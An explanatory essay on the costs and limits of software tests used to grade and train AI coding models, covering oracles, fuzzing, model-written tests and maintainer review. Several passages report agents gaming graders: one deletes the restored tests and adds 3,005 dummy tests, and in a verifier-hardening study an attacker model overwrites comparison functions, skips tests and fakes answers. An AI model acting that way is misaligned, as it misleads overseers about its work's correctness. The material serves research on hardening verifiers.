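One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. To pass, an agent needed at least 3,000 successful tests. One agent decided that doing the work honestly was infeasible. The grader restored the original tests before building the program, so the agent wrote a build script that would erase them and add 3,005 dummy tests. Checks on the tests and the programming tools caught the cheating.

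Such defences take work. Before releasing the tasks, Desai and colleagues had other agents try to cheat, and the team found and fixed 12 exploits. In the final tasks, some verifiers confirm that nobody has altered the programming tools, and others rebuild the test software from scratch before scoring.

The audit found no rewarded cheating, but it may have missed exploits it could not recognise. The researchers note that an agent may fit its program to the visible tests without leaving evidence. Even when exploits are blocked, a program can pass the tests and still be incorrect, as TestJack's results for two of these tasks showed.

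The tasks also show how much the size of a test suite depends on its oracle:

| What the agent builds | Source of right answers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that helps editors analyse Java code | An existing tool | 68,186 |
| An interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers | The format's standard test suite | 31,767 |
| A C compiler | An existing compiler | 896 |
| A social network | Mainly tests written for the task, plus an AI judge | 22 |
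| A payments service | Tests written for the task, using a real payment company's software | 12 |

The counts are not directly comparable, because one test of the payments service can contain many checks. Even so, a developer who can consult an existing program can produce thousands of right answers automatically. For the social network, people had to decide what to check, and an AI judge used the website in a browser to look for problems the other tests missed. In a similar task, building a workplace chat service, one submission passed all the tests of its internal workings, but the judge found that users could not get past the registration window.

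### 404 hours of repairs

The repair of SWE-bench Pro gives some idea of how much work it takes to maintain tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded another 89. Twenty-three professional engineers spent 404 hours on the project.

The paper's detailed account links the 404 hours to problems that AI audits had flagged on 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. Dividing the hours by all 480 tasks would therefore understate the time a careful review takes. Most of the other repairs were small edits to instructions or grading files. When an engineer changed an instruction because of a confirmed problem, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a program from the new text. The team kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests.

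These tasks are also small. According to Scale Labs, the reference solutions in SWE-bench Pro change an average of 107 lines in about four files. A similar review of a whole new application would probably take much longer, although nobody has measured how review time grows with program size.

The 404 hours produced very few new tests. The engineers did not write any, so the team discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little and repaired only one, by adding a single check. The work mainly corrected faulty grading software and instructions that left out requirements. This helps explain why some of Rajan's attacks still succeeded on the repaired benchmark.

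### SQLite's 92 million lines of tests

The database program SQLite shows how much test code careful developers can write. In 2023, SQLite had about 155,800 lines of program code and 92 million lines of test code, or 590 lines of tests for every line of program.

This ratio greatly exaggerates the human labour. Much of the test code is probably data for 7.2 million queries, which the developers run on SQLite and other databases to check that the answers match. TH3, one of SQLite's four main test systems, is a better guide to the labour involved. It has about a million lines, nearly seven times as many as the program, and 50,362 distinct test cases.

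SQLite's ratio of test code to program code has not risen steadily with the program's size. It was 647 for version 3.7.0, which had 70,600 lines, and 745 in 2017, when the program had 122,900. The ratio then fell, because the program grew by 27% between 2017 and 2023 while its test code grew by less than 1%. A mature project with a huge collection of tests can evidently add features without adding tests at the same rate, but line counts cannot show whether the new code is as well tested as the old.

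TH3 achieves full branch coverage of SQLite's core, meaning that every decision in the code goes both ways at least once during testing. Branch coverage needs far fewer tests than covering every combination of outcomes. If a program makes ten independent yes-or-no decisions, two tests can send each of them both ways and still leave 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations untried.

For much of SQLite's history, its developers concentrated on this kind of coverage. A new fuzzer, AFL, appeared in 2014. AFL records which parts of a program each input reaches and builds further inputs from those that reach new parts. For a while, fuzzers found many bugs in SQLite. The developers still maintain full coverage, but they now spend most of their testing computation on fuzzing, which tries hundreds of millions of inputs a day.

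### The rising price of the next bug

Fuzzing needs little human work for each input, but new bugs take much more computing power to find as testing continues. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 programs and found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines. If each additional bug requires doubling the number of machines, ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many.

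The reason is that testing finds the easy bugs first. Suppose that one input in 1,000 triggers the most common bug in a program, and each further bug is ten times rarer than the one before. A machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second takes about a second to find the first bug, nearly three hours to find the fifth and almost four months to find the eighth. In one day, it will almost certainly find the first five bugs and has a 58% chance of finding the sixth. Ten machines will find the first five much sooner, but in a full day they will get only about one bug further, almost certainly finding the sixth and having a 58% chance of finding the seventh.

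Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines from recordings of real fuzzing runs. They calculated what would have happened if the same inputs had arrived faster, assuming that the machines shared their discoveries instantly, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

The rule applies to a fixed fuzzer, and a better method can find bugs that running the same fuzzer on more machines would not. SQLite's developers built a fuzzer that changes a query and the database file at the same time. It found faults that earlier fuzzers had missed because they changed only one or the other. In the Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 read code and found bugs that it never found by fuzzing.

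Böhme and Falk also counted only bugs that crashed the program or triggered a built-in error check, which a computer can detect without being given the correct output. To catch a booking system giving two patients the same appointment without reporting an error, a developer needs both an input that triggers the mistake and a rule for recognising it.

### Tests that developers write once

Developers who use tests for training can spread the cost of the tests over many attempts. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain reported in Epoch AI's newsletter on the market for training environments, which bundle tasks with graders and the software needed to attempt them. They gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and suppliers. A typical task cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but rarely did.

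The software around a task can cost more than the task itself. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that a copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's sources mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the chat service Slack. A developer can use one such copy for hundreds of tasks.

These prices are modest beside the cost of training. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates $1.50 per attempt, assuming 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at $15 per million. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task on each of five occasions, the computing costs $480. Mechanize expected the cost per task to grow about fivefold within a year, to roughly $2,400. The company sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers pay for better ones, but readers can easily redo its arithmetic with other numbers.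 At 320 attempts, even a $20,000 task adds only $62.50 to the cost of each attempt.

Running most test suites costs far less than expert time, as people who defend test-based rewards often argue. SQLite's developers run about 248.5 million tests with TH3 before each release, which no group of people could do by hand. But the model's own attempts are expensive, especially on long tasks. Desai and colleagues report that a single run of a *SWE-Marathon* task can cost hundreds of dollars. At $100 a run, 320 attempts would cost $32,000. This expense strengthens the case for good tests in training, because a developer who saves $1,000 on a grader may spend far more training a model on the grader's mistakes.

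Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Although these figures come from different companies, they also suggest that developers could afford to spend considerably more on tests. But money may not be the main limit. The people Barber and Denain consulted said it was hard to manage many task writers and check their work without letting quality fall.

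Reusing tasks also has limits. A model learns little from a task once nearly every attempt passes, and one of Barber and Denain's sources suggested dropping tasks at a pass rate of around 70%. Stronger models also expose faults that weaker ones never reached. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues studied capable agents' failed attempts and flagged 39 possibly faulty tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed. Engineers later rejected some of the flags from these two audits. Tests can also go wrong without being edited. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes tasks in Terminal-Bench that changed after release because they relied on outside software, websites or services. Models can do some of the maintenance, as in the automated repair loop that *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes, but it still costs money.

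The cost of testing is much harder to spread when the aim is to certify one program. A hospital that commissions its own booking system needs tests for its own rules, and it cannot spread the cost over thousands of training attempts or share it with other users. A company that trains models can also choose tasks that are easy to check, such as rewriting programs that already work, while the hospital has to test the system it needs.

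## Tests written and repaired by models

A hospital that needs tests for its booking system could use a model to write them, which would be much cheaper than hiring engineers. The model might even include cases that engineers would miss. But each test also has to specify what the booking system should do, and the model may not have that information.

### Choosing an input and knowing the answer

A model can choose a test's input by guessing where a program might go wrong, but stating the right answer takes the same understanding as writing the program. Wrong answers also do more harm than uninformative inputs, which only waste a little computing time. A test with a wrong answer rejects correct programs and may reward faulty ones.

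For the median function, a model might propose the list (1, 2, 3, 4) as a test input because lists of even length often cause errors. If it treats the median as always being one of the numbers in the list, it may give 3 as the expected answer. The test would then reject the only correct program in the first section's example and accept the one that returns a single middle element.

*DuET* (2026) expresses this dependence in a formula. If a correct program already exists, running it gives the expected answer. Otherwise, the predicted answer is e(g(d), i), where g writes a program from the description d and e runs it on the input i, so the answer is only as reliable as the program the model wrote.

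### Inputs from a model, answers from people

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, had a model choose the inputs and took the answers from programs that people had written. They built tests for 26,600 programming contest problems that already had accepted solutions. The model, GPT-4o, supplied inputs in three ways:

- It wrote ten small inputs directly.
- It wrote short programs that generate larger random inputs within the problem's limits.
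- It described flawed approaches that a programmer might take, then wrote programs that generate inputs to defeat them.

Another model-written program discarded inputs that broke the problem's rules. The researchers then ran up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs and accepted the answers if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of those inputs. The model's work cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

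One contest problem shows why the third kind of input matters. The program must compute the total length of the paths from every point in a tree (a branching network) to its root. A slow program follows each path step by step. In a randomly grown tree of 100,000 points, a typical path has about a dozen steps, so the program takes roughly a million steps. If the points form a single chain, the average path has 50,000 steps and the program takes about 5 billion. Random trees almost never look like chains, but a model can think of the chain if it asks how the slow program would fail.

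The table shows what share of passing programs were correct on the hardest problems. Human solutions supplied the answers in every row, so the improvement down each column comes from better inputs.

| Inputs in the test suite | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by the model | 8% | 47% |
| Plus random generators | 48% | 77% |
| Plus inputs aimed at flawed approaches | 56% | 82% |

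Many wrong programs passed even the full suite. The figures are lower for the smaller model, probably because fewer of its programs were correct to begin with.

He and colleagues also used their tests to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems. The share of new problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 38.5% to 39.4%, whereas training with an older set of tests lowered it to 37.0%. Given ten attempts, the model trained with the new tests solved 64.8%, and the one trained with the older tests solved 57.1%. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so the changes on first attempts amount to one or two problems.

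Without human solutions, a model has to check the tests as well as write them. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated problems and tests from existing code and used a 32-billion-parameter model for quality control. Training on those tests for only 80 steps substantially improved a Qwen coding model on two sets of Python exercises. A capable model can therefore write tests good enough to train a weaker one, but a company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write or check its tests.

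### Agreement between programs and tests

Without a trusted program, a developer can let a model's programs and tests check each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced an influential way of doing this:

1. Ask a model for many programs and, separately, for many tests.
2. Run every program on every test.
3. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Multiply the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and choose a program from the group with the highest score.

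In one exercise, the program had to report whether every number in a list was below a limit. The model wrote 61 correct programs, which passed 218 of its tests. Another 30 programs wrongly allowed numbers equal to the limit but passed 226 tests, because some of the tests contained the same mistake. Counting tests alone would have favoured the incorrect programs. Multiplying the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they passed favoured the correct ones, by 13,298 to 6,780.

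With the strongest model that Chen and colleagues tried, the method raised the success rate from 47.0% to 65.8% on simple Python exercises, but only from 0.7% to 2.1% on much harder contest problems. Those models are long obsolete, but newer systems still rely on agreement. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), for example, uses agreement to filter out bad tests when no correct program exists.

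The method assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. Both assumptions fail when the model misreads the task. In one exercise, the program had to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the sum of the list's first and last values was odd or even. The description was awkwardly worded, and four of the model's programs added up every number in the list. Three added only the first and last values, as intended, but were outvoted.

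Such failures were common with one of the weaker models. On 53 of 164 exercises, it wrote at least one correct program that the method did not rank first. The researchers attributed about four fifths of these cases to the model's failure to understand the description.

### What shared mistakes do to a second opinion

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of bugs. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same bugs, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, the share that both miss is

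m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%, more than five times what independence would give.

Adding more checkers does not solve the problem if they all miss some of the same bugs. In the last column of the table, every checker misses the same 5% of bugs, and each independently misses enough of the remaining bugs to bring its total to 10%.

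| Checkers | Bugs missed by all, if independent | Bugs missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

Mathematical guarantees for voting also assume that the test suites are independent. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives how reliable model-written tests must be for a majority vote to select a correct program. If the tests exercise every branch of the code and there are enough suites, each expected answer needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. But a hundred suites that repeat the same misreading provide little more evidence than one suite.

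Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but it does not ensure independence. The two large models in Zhang's comparison judged each other's programs about as badly as their own. A developer can measure the overlap between two checkers on programs with known bugs, though this may be a poor guide to their overlap on bugs nobody has found.

### Training test writers against coders

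The Qwen Team calls for constant improvement of verifiers, and several research groups have tried to automate this by letting tests and programs develop together.

In *EvolveCoder* (2026), Ruan, Jiang and colleagues had eight models write eight programs each for every problem. They gave a test-writing model some of the 64 programs' results on the existing tests, and it wrote new tests aimed at cases the old ones had missed. It also tried to write tests that some, but not all, of the programs that had so far behaved alike would pass. After three rounds, the average problem had 35 tests instead of 11, and the pass rate had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%.

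A lower pass rate could mean that the tests catch more bugs or that more of the tests' expected outputs are wrong. The training results are better evidence that the tests improved. A small model averaged 44.8% on existing benchmarks before training, 46.6% after training with the initial tests and 49.0% after training with the final ones.

To remove tests with wrong answers, Ruan and colleagues discarded any test that fewer than 10% of the programs passed. This works if the models usually produce the right answer. But on a problem that only six of the 64 programs solve, the rule would also discard a valid test that only those six pass. *ACE* (2026) describes a milder rule, which discards only tests that every program fails. Both rules can discard tests that would expose a mistake nearly all the models make.

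Other systems train the test writer as well. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a coder and a tester together and gives the tester a higher reward when the coder's program fails. The two are separate models because a single model could collude with itself, for instance by writing tests that its own programs easily pass. *ATGen* (2025) also trains the tester on faulty programs that it currently fails to catch, so that the bugs keep getting harder.

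A tester rewarded for making programs fail can also hack its reward by writing tests with wrong answers, which every correct program fails. *ATGen* therefore also rewards accurate answers, which requires knowing the correct ones. Shi and colleagues ran each test on a known correct solution and penalised tests that the solution failed. Tests that it passed earned more reward the more branches of the code they exercised. Even so, the model neglected unusual inputs until the team increased the reward for reaching the last few branches.

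Some systems train without known solutions. *RM -RF* (2026) describes one called CURE, in which the coder and tester learn only from each other's results. This allows training on many more problems, but if both models misread a task in the same way, nothing in the training corrects the error.

### Most of the repairs did not work

Rajan, whose attacks had exposed weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to repair those tests. Each repair test had to pass on the reference solution and fail on a particular patch that had passed the original tests by cheating.

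In the run that first checked each new test against the reference solution, 105 tests gave a clear result, and 65 of them (61.9%) rejected the reference. Rajan examined six faulty tests from another run and found ordinary programming errors, such as importing code from the wrong place and expecting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

An AI judge also read the tests and decided whether each would block the cheat. Across four runs it answered yes 92 times. Running the tests showed whether the judge was right in 61 of those cases, and it was right in 31. In 14 of the others the test rejected the reference solution, and in 16 it accepted both the solution and the cheat. In the run without a reference check, the judge considered seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but only one was.

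The experiment was small, and Sonnet 4 is far behind current models. Using newer models and running every test, Rajan later obtained working repairs for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith training data. This result may be due as much to the newer models as to the stricter procedure. In both experiments, though, running a test on two patches took little effort and caught errors that reading had missed.

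A test can also pass this check and still reject other correct solutions, like the overly narrow tests in OpenAI's audits.

### Only one suite in eleven judges every patch correctly

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well model-written tests distinguish correct from wrong patches across many different solutions to the same task. They collected 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks, an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. Models then wrote tests for the same tasks. A perfect suite had to fail on the original buggy code, pass on the reference solution, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one.

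| Test writer | Reproduces the bug and accepts the reference | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Perfect suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.21% was the best result among twelve combinations of models and agent software, although its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. Requiring a perfect suite is a strict standard, since a suite fails if it misclassifies even one of more than 130 patches. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks on which models consistently reproduced the bug.

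For training, the average rates matter more than the number of perfect suites. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of wrong ones, so their J, the difference between those rates, was at least 0.39. Claude Opus 5 produced fewer perfect suites, but its tests had a J of at least 0.53, so they might provide a better reward. J does not measure how much harm the suites' repeated errors would do.

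Some of the counted errors occur where the task description is incomplete and the model's tests differ from the official ones. One task was to let Caddy, a web server, accept several default network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. Its tests also required an error message if the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The task description covers neither the order nor empty settings, but the benchmark treats both choices as mistakes because the official tests determine which patches count as correct.

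Lu and colleagues also found that learning to write tests may help a model fix bugs. They added examples of test writing to a Qwen model's training, selecting the examples by how well their tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The share of the model's test suites that were perfect rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. However, the model trained on 4 billion more tokens than the comparison model, which may account for part of the gain.

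### A weaker model defends the verifier

If people can no longer judge a coding system's work, they might use an older model they trust more to protect its tests. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can work by using GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, to strengthen verifiers and then having stronger models attack them.

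The process starts by isolating the grader, which receives only the files that the agent is supposed to produce. Software makes the initial list of those files by running the reference solution and recording what changes. Luna then works in a loop:

1. As the attacker, it reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. A judge confirms that any success is really a cheat.
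2. As the repairer, it studies the attack, the reference solution and examples of honest work. It can change the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files that the grader receives.
3. If the repair passes three checks, the attacker starts again on the new version. If it fails, the repairer learns why and tries again.

The three checks are meant to stop the repairer from blocking cheats by making the task unfair. First, a reviewing model rejects changes that weaken a real test or alter what the task requires. Second, honest solutions are rerun, and all of them must still pass. Third, a solver must complete the task from the original instructions, without seeing the reference solution or the verifier.

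The last check caught a mistake in the repair of a task to build an image classifier. All 11 earlier solutions passed after the repair, but a new honest solution failed because it used a file that the grader no longer received. The repairer added the file to the list of files the grader receives and kept its other changes.

The loop ran for up to 15 rounds on each of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5, which had not been part of the loop, then attacked the results.

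| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded | Original verifier | After isolation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks after reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts at the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation blocked most of the known exploits but hardly affected an attacker who could read the verifier. Nearly all of the drop in that attacker's success rate came from the repair rounds, which lowered it to 76.8% after two rounds and 67.0% after ten. The rate was still falling when the loop ended. The team's recorded model calls cost about $1.45 per task.

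Repeated attacks mattered because each repair could introduce a new weakness. In a task to fix the astronomy library Astropy, the attacker first replaced the real tests with its own. After a repair, it disabled the function that compared answers. The repairer wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, it made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. When the researchers instead collected attacks and repaired the verifier only once, with the same three checks, Opus 5's informed attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

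Access to the verifier's code partly made up for Luna's weaker ability. When Luna had to attack without that access, 91.2% of Opus 5's informed attacks still beat the finished verifiers. The three checks were just as important for honest attempts, whose success rate dropped to 71.2% without them. Informed attacks also succeeded less often without the checks, at 57.5%.

The results were less favourable on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and its informed attacks from 98.9% to 74.2%. Honest success fell by 5 percentage points for Opus 5 and by 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

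These experiments show that a weaker model can make a stronger one's cheating much harder, at least when the difference in ability is modest. Luna and the attackers were all models of the same period, and a future system might find kinds of attack that Luna could not anticipate. Zeng and colleagues also did not train a model on the repaired verifiers. A model in training usually cannot read the verifier, but it can learn from its rewards which shortcuts work. If an exploit succeeded in 12% of attempts, reinforcement learning would have plenty of examples to amplify.

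The loop also depends on tasks that the weaker side already understands. It uses a reference solution to set up the isolation and guide the repairs. A repair passes the third check only if the solver completes the task unaided, so the loop cannot accept any repair to a task that is too hard for the solver.

The loop looks only for deliberate cheats, so an honest attempt that fails on some unusual input does not lead to a repair. If the verifier accepts such a program, the study counts it as an honest success.

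### When there is no reference solution

For the hardest tasks a superhuman coding system takes on, there may be no earlier program or person that can supply the correct outputs for tests. The system itself may be able to supply them, but its tests would tend to repeat its mistakes about the task, and training could reward it for writing tests that are easy to pass. An older model may make more independent mistakes, but it may not be capable enough at the task to produce the correct outputs.

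In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreement among programs can replace expected outputs. They had small Qwen models write test inputs for contest problems, without expected outputs, and ran a group of programs on those inputs. Each program's score was the share of inputs on which it gave the group's most common output. The researchers then used hidden tests to see which programs were wrong.

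| Program's agreement with the majority | Wrong, from Qwen3-4B | Wrong, from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| On half the inputs or fewer | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| On every input | 44.2% | 51.9% |

Agreement with the majority was some evidence that a program was correct, but about half of the programs that agreed on every input were still wrong. Overall, about three quarters of the two models' programs were wrong.

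Rewarding agreement directly did little good. The smaller model's first-attempt success rate rose from 26.0% to 27.8%, but the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9% as its programs became less varied. Xu and colleagues then tried only discouraging the programs that agreed least, without rewarding the others. First-attempt success rose to 36.7%, and success within 16 attempts rose to 46.3%. Both figures were higher than when they trained the model on the problems' public tests, which had correct answers but missed many bugs.

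A developer can therefore improve a model without knowing any right answers, at least on contest problems and with small models. The method still penalises a correct program if most of the others make the same mistake. That could be a serious problem on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where correct programs may be rare.

For some tasks, a simple but slow program can supply the missing answers. In the tree problem, the program that follows every path step by step is too slow for a chain of 100,000 points, but it is correct and easy to understand. Its answers on thousands of small trees can be used to check a faster program that nobody understands. The faster program could still fail on large trees, and many kinds of software have no simple version to compare with.

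Testers can also check how a program's answers relate to one another, a technique called metamorphic testing. Negating every number in a list should also negate its median. The program that returns one middle element gives 3 for (1, 2, 3, 4) and −2 for (−1, −2, −3, −4). These answers are inconsistent, so the tester knows the program is wrong without knowing that the first list's median is 2.5.

A model can suggest many relations that should hold between a program's outputs on related inputs. For example, if a program is meant to compute the median of a list, shuffling the list should leave the result unchanged, and adding 10 to every number should raise it by 10. But a program that returns the mean instead satisfies both relations on every list. To reject it, someone has to know that the user wanted the median.

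## Requirements that tests leave out

A requirement to use the median instead of the mean is easy to state and test, but many requirements are not. A hospital's booking system could pass every test its developers wrote and still fall short in three ways.

| Gap | Example | Why another test of the stated behaviour does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the requirement | The system should record who cancelled an appointment | Testers working from the specification have no reason to check |
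| The requirement is hard to test | No stranger may read a patient's records | A test tries one way in, and the requirement covers all of them |
| Users discover the requirement on seeing the result | Receptionists need two doctors' calendars side by side | Nobody knows about it while writing the tests |

A requirement can move out of this table as people learn what the system needs to do. Once the hospital writes down that the system must record who cancelled an appointment, a tester can check it in minutes. Adding thousands of tests for behaviour already in the specification would make bugs in that behaviour less likely, but would not check requirements the specification omits.

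Training tasks from GitHub leave a lot unstated because, as OpenAI notes, maintainers and contributors wrote the bug reports for each other and often settled the details in long exchanges.

A test-based reward gives a program the same score whether or not it meets an untested requirement. A model may still meet the requirement because of good habits it learned from human code, but the reward doesn't strengthen those habits. METR therefore suspected that models would do better on work that can be scored automatically than on other work, and ran two studies comparing whether code passes the tests with whether it is fit to use.

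### What a bug report does not mention

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the smaller study, which used 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests.

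The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge, or add to the project, without substantial further work. They looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function does not work correctly | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
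| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or change | 64% | 50% |

Pull requests that passed the tests were much more likely to have a working main function than those that failed, and the two groups otherwise differed little. Four pull requests are too few for reliable percentages, but the pattern is what one would expect if the tests check only the main function.

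METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

A developer could close part of this gap in an afternoon by turning formatting rules into automated tests and adding them to the reward. Documentation is harder to test, because a program can confirm that an explanation exists but not that it helps anyone.

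Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software needs. METR also used simple agent software and a model that is far out of date, so the study is better evidence of what tests omit than of what current agents can do.

### Half the passing patches were not fit to merge

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written for 95 tasks by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

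The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had once accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower in maintainer review than on the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so how well passing the tests predicts acceptance depends heavily on the project. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed.

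Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue, or broke other code. Better tests could catch these false acceptances. The maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions. Similar numbers of patches from GPT-5 (61), Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63) passed the tests and went to review, so a reward based on those tests would have scored the three models nearly the same. Yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker.

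Maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted, although on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to acceptable. Reasonable reviewers of the same project evidently apply somewhat different standards, or the standards change over time. Either would make the missing requirements harder to write down.

The gap also affects forecasts. METR used each kind of verdict to calculate a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Both numbers are imprecise because the benchmark contains few long tasks, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

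METR does not present these results as a permanent limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Maintainer approval seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were state of the art at release.

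### Why nobody has a test for maintainability

A program is maintainable if people can easily change it later. A test runs the program as it is now, but maintainability depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet. A developer could estimate maintainability by timing programmers as they make a few likely changes, but that would take hours instead of seconds and would still depend on guessing which changes will come.

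METR's 2025 update raises the possibility that models will not need tidy, well-documented code, because they remember more and type faster than people. METR thinks this fairly unlikely, because such standards seem useful to anyone as a project grows. Clear code also lets people notice problems that the tests missed, so a reward that ignores clarity can leave overseers more dependent on the tests.

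Human approval can't reliably replace measurement either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes by coding agents that were supposed to make existing programs faster. Of 30 such changes that maintainers had merged, 18 clearly improved performance on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown the difference. The speed requirement was explicit and could have been checked by timing the programs, but people merged the changes without evidence that anyone had done so.

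### No input may do harm

The claim that a booking system never shows a patient's records to a stranger covers every possible input. So does the claim that a median function is always right, but rare faults matter less there. Attackers do not choose inputs at random, so the 3/N bound does not limit what they find. If one request in a trillion exposes the records, an ordinary user will probably never send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

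Passing a test for one attack is also little evidence that a program will stop similar attacks. When Rajan asked a model to cheat on SWE-bench Pro V2, one of its patches added an option meant to protect a program from untrusted arguments, but the option rejected only the two arguments that the tests tried. Rajan's reviewing model also found a rewarded patch with a security flaw in the R2E-Gym training data, where nobody had asked for cheating. The patch sent a website's cookie, a piece of data that can identify a logged-in user, to every related subdomain, even though the user had chosen a setting meant to prevent that.

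Harmful inputs can go unnoticed for a long time even in software that people use constantly, such as PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The project's *News Archive* (2026) warns that attackers could use them to run their own code on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz as saying that the underlying flaws had existed for decades.

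One flaw appears when PHP runs out of memory while recording the details of a request. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP then jumps straight to its cleanup code, which treats the half-built data as complete. In the other flaw, information about one request can survive after PHP has released the memory that held it, and a second request may use that stale information.

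A conventional test sends a request and checks the reply. It would miss both flaws, because the request causes trouble only if memory runs out at a particular moment or an earlier request has gone wrong in a particular way. For security, then, the "input" includes how much memory is left and what the server did before. Testers can look for this danger, but only if someone has thought of it first. SQLite's developers, for instance, deliberately make memory allocations fail at one point after another.

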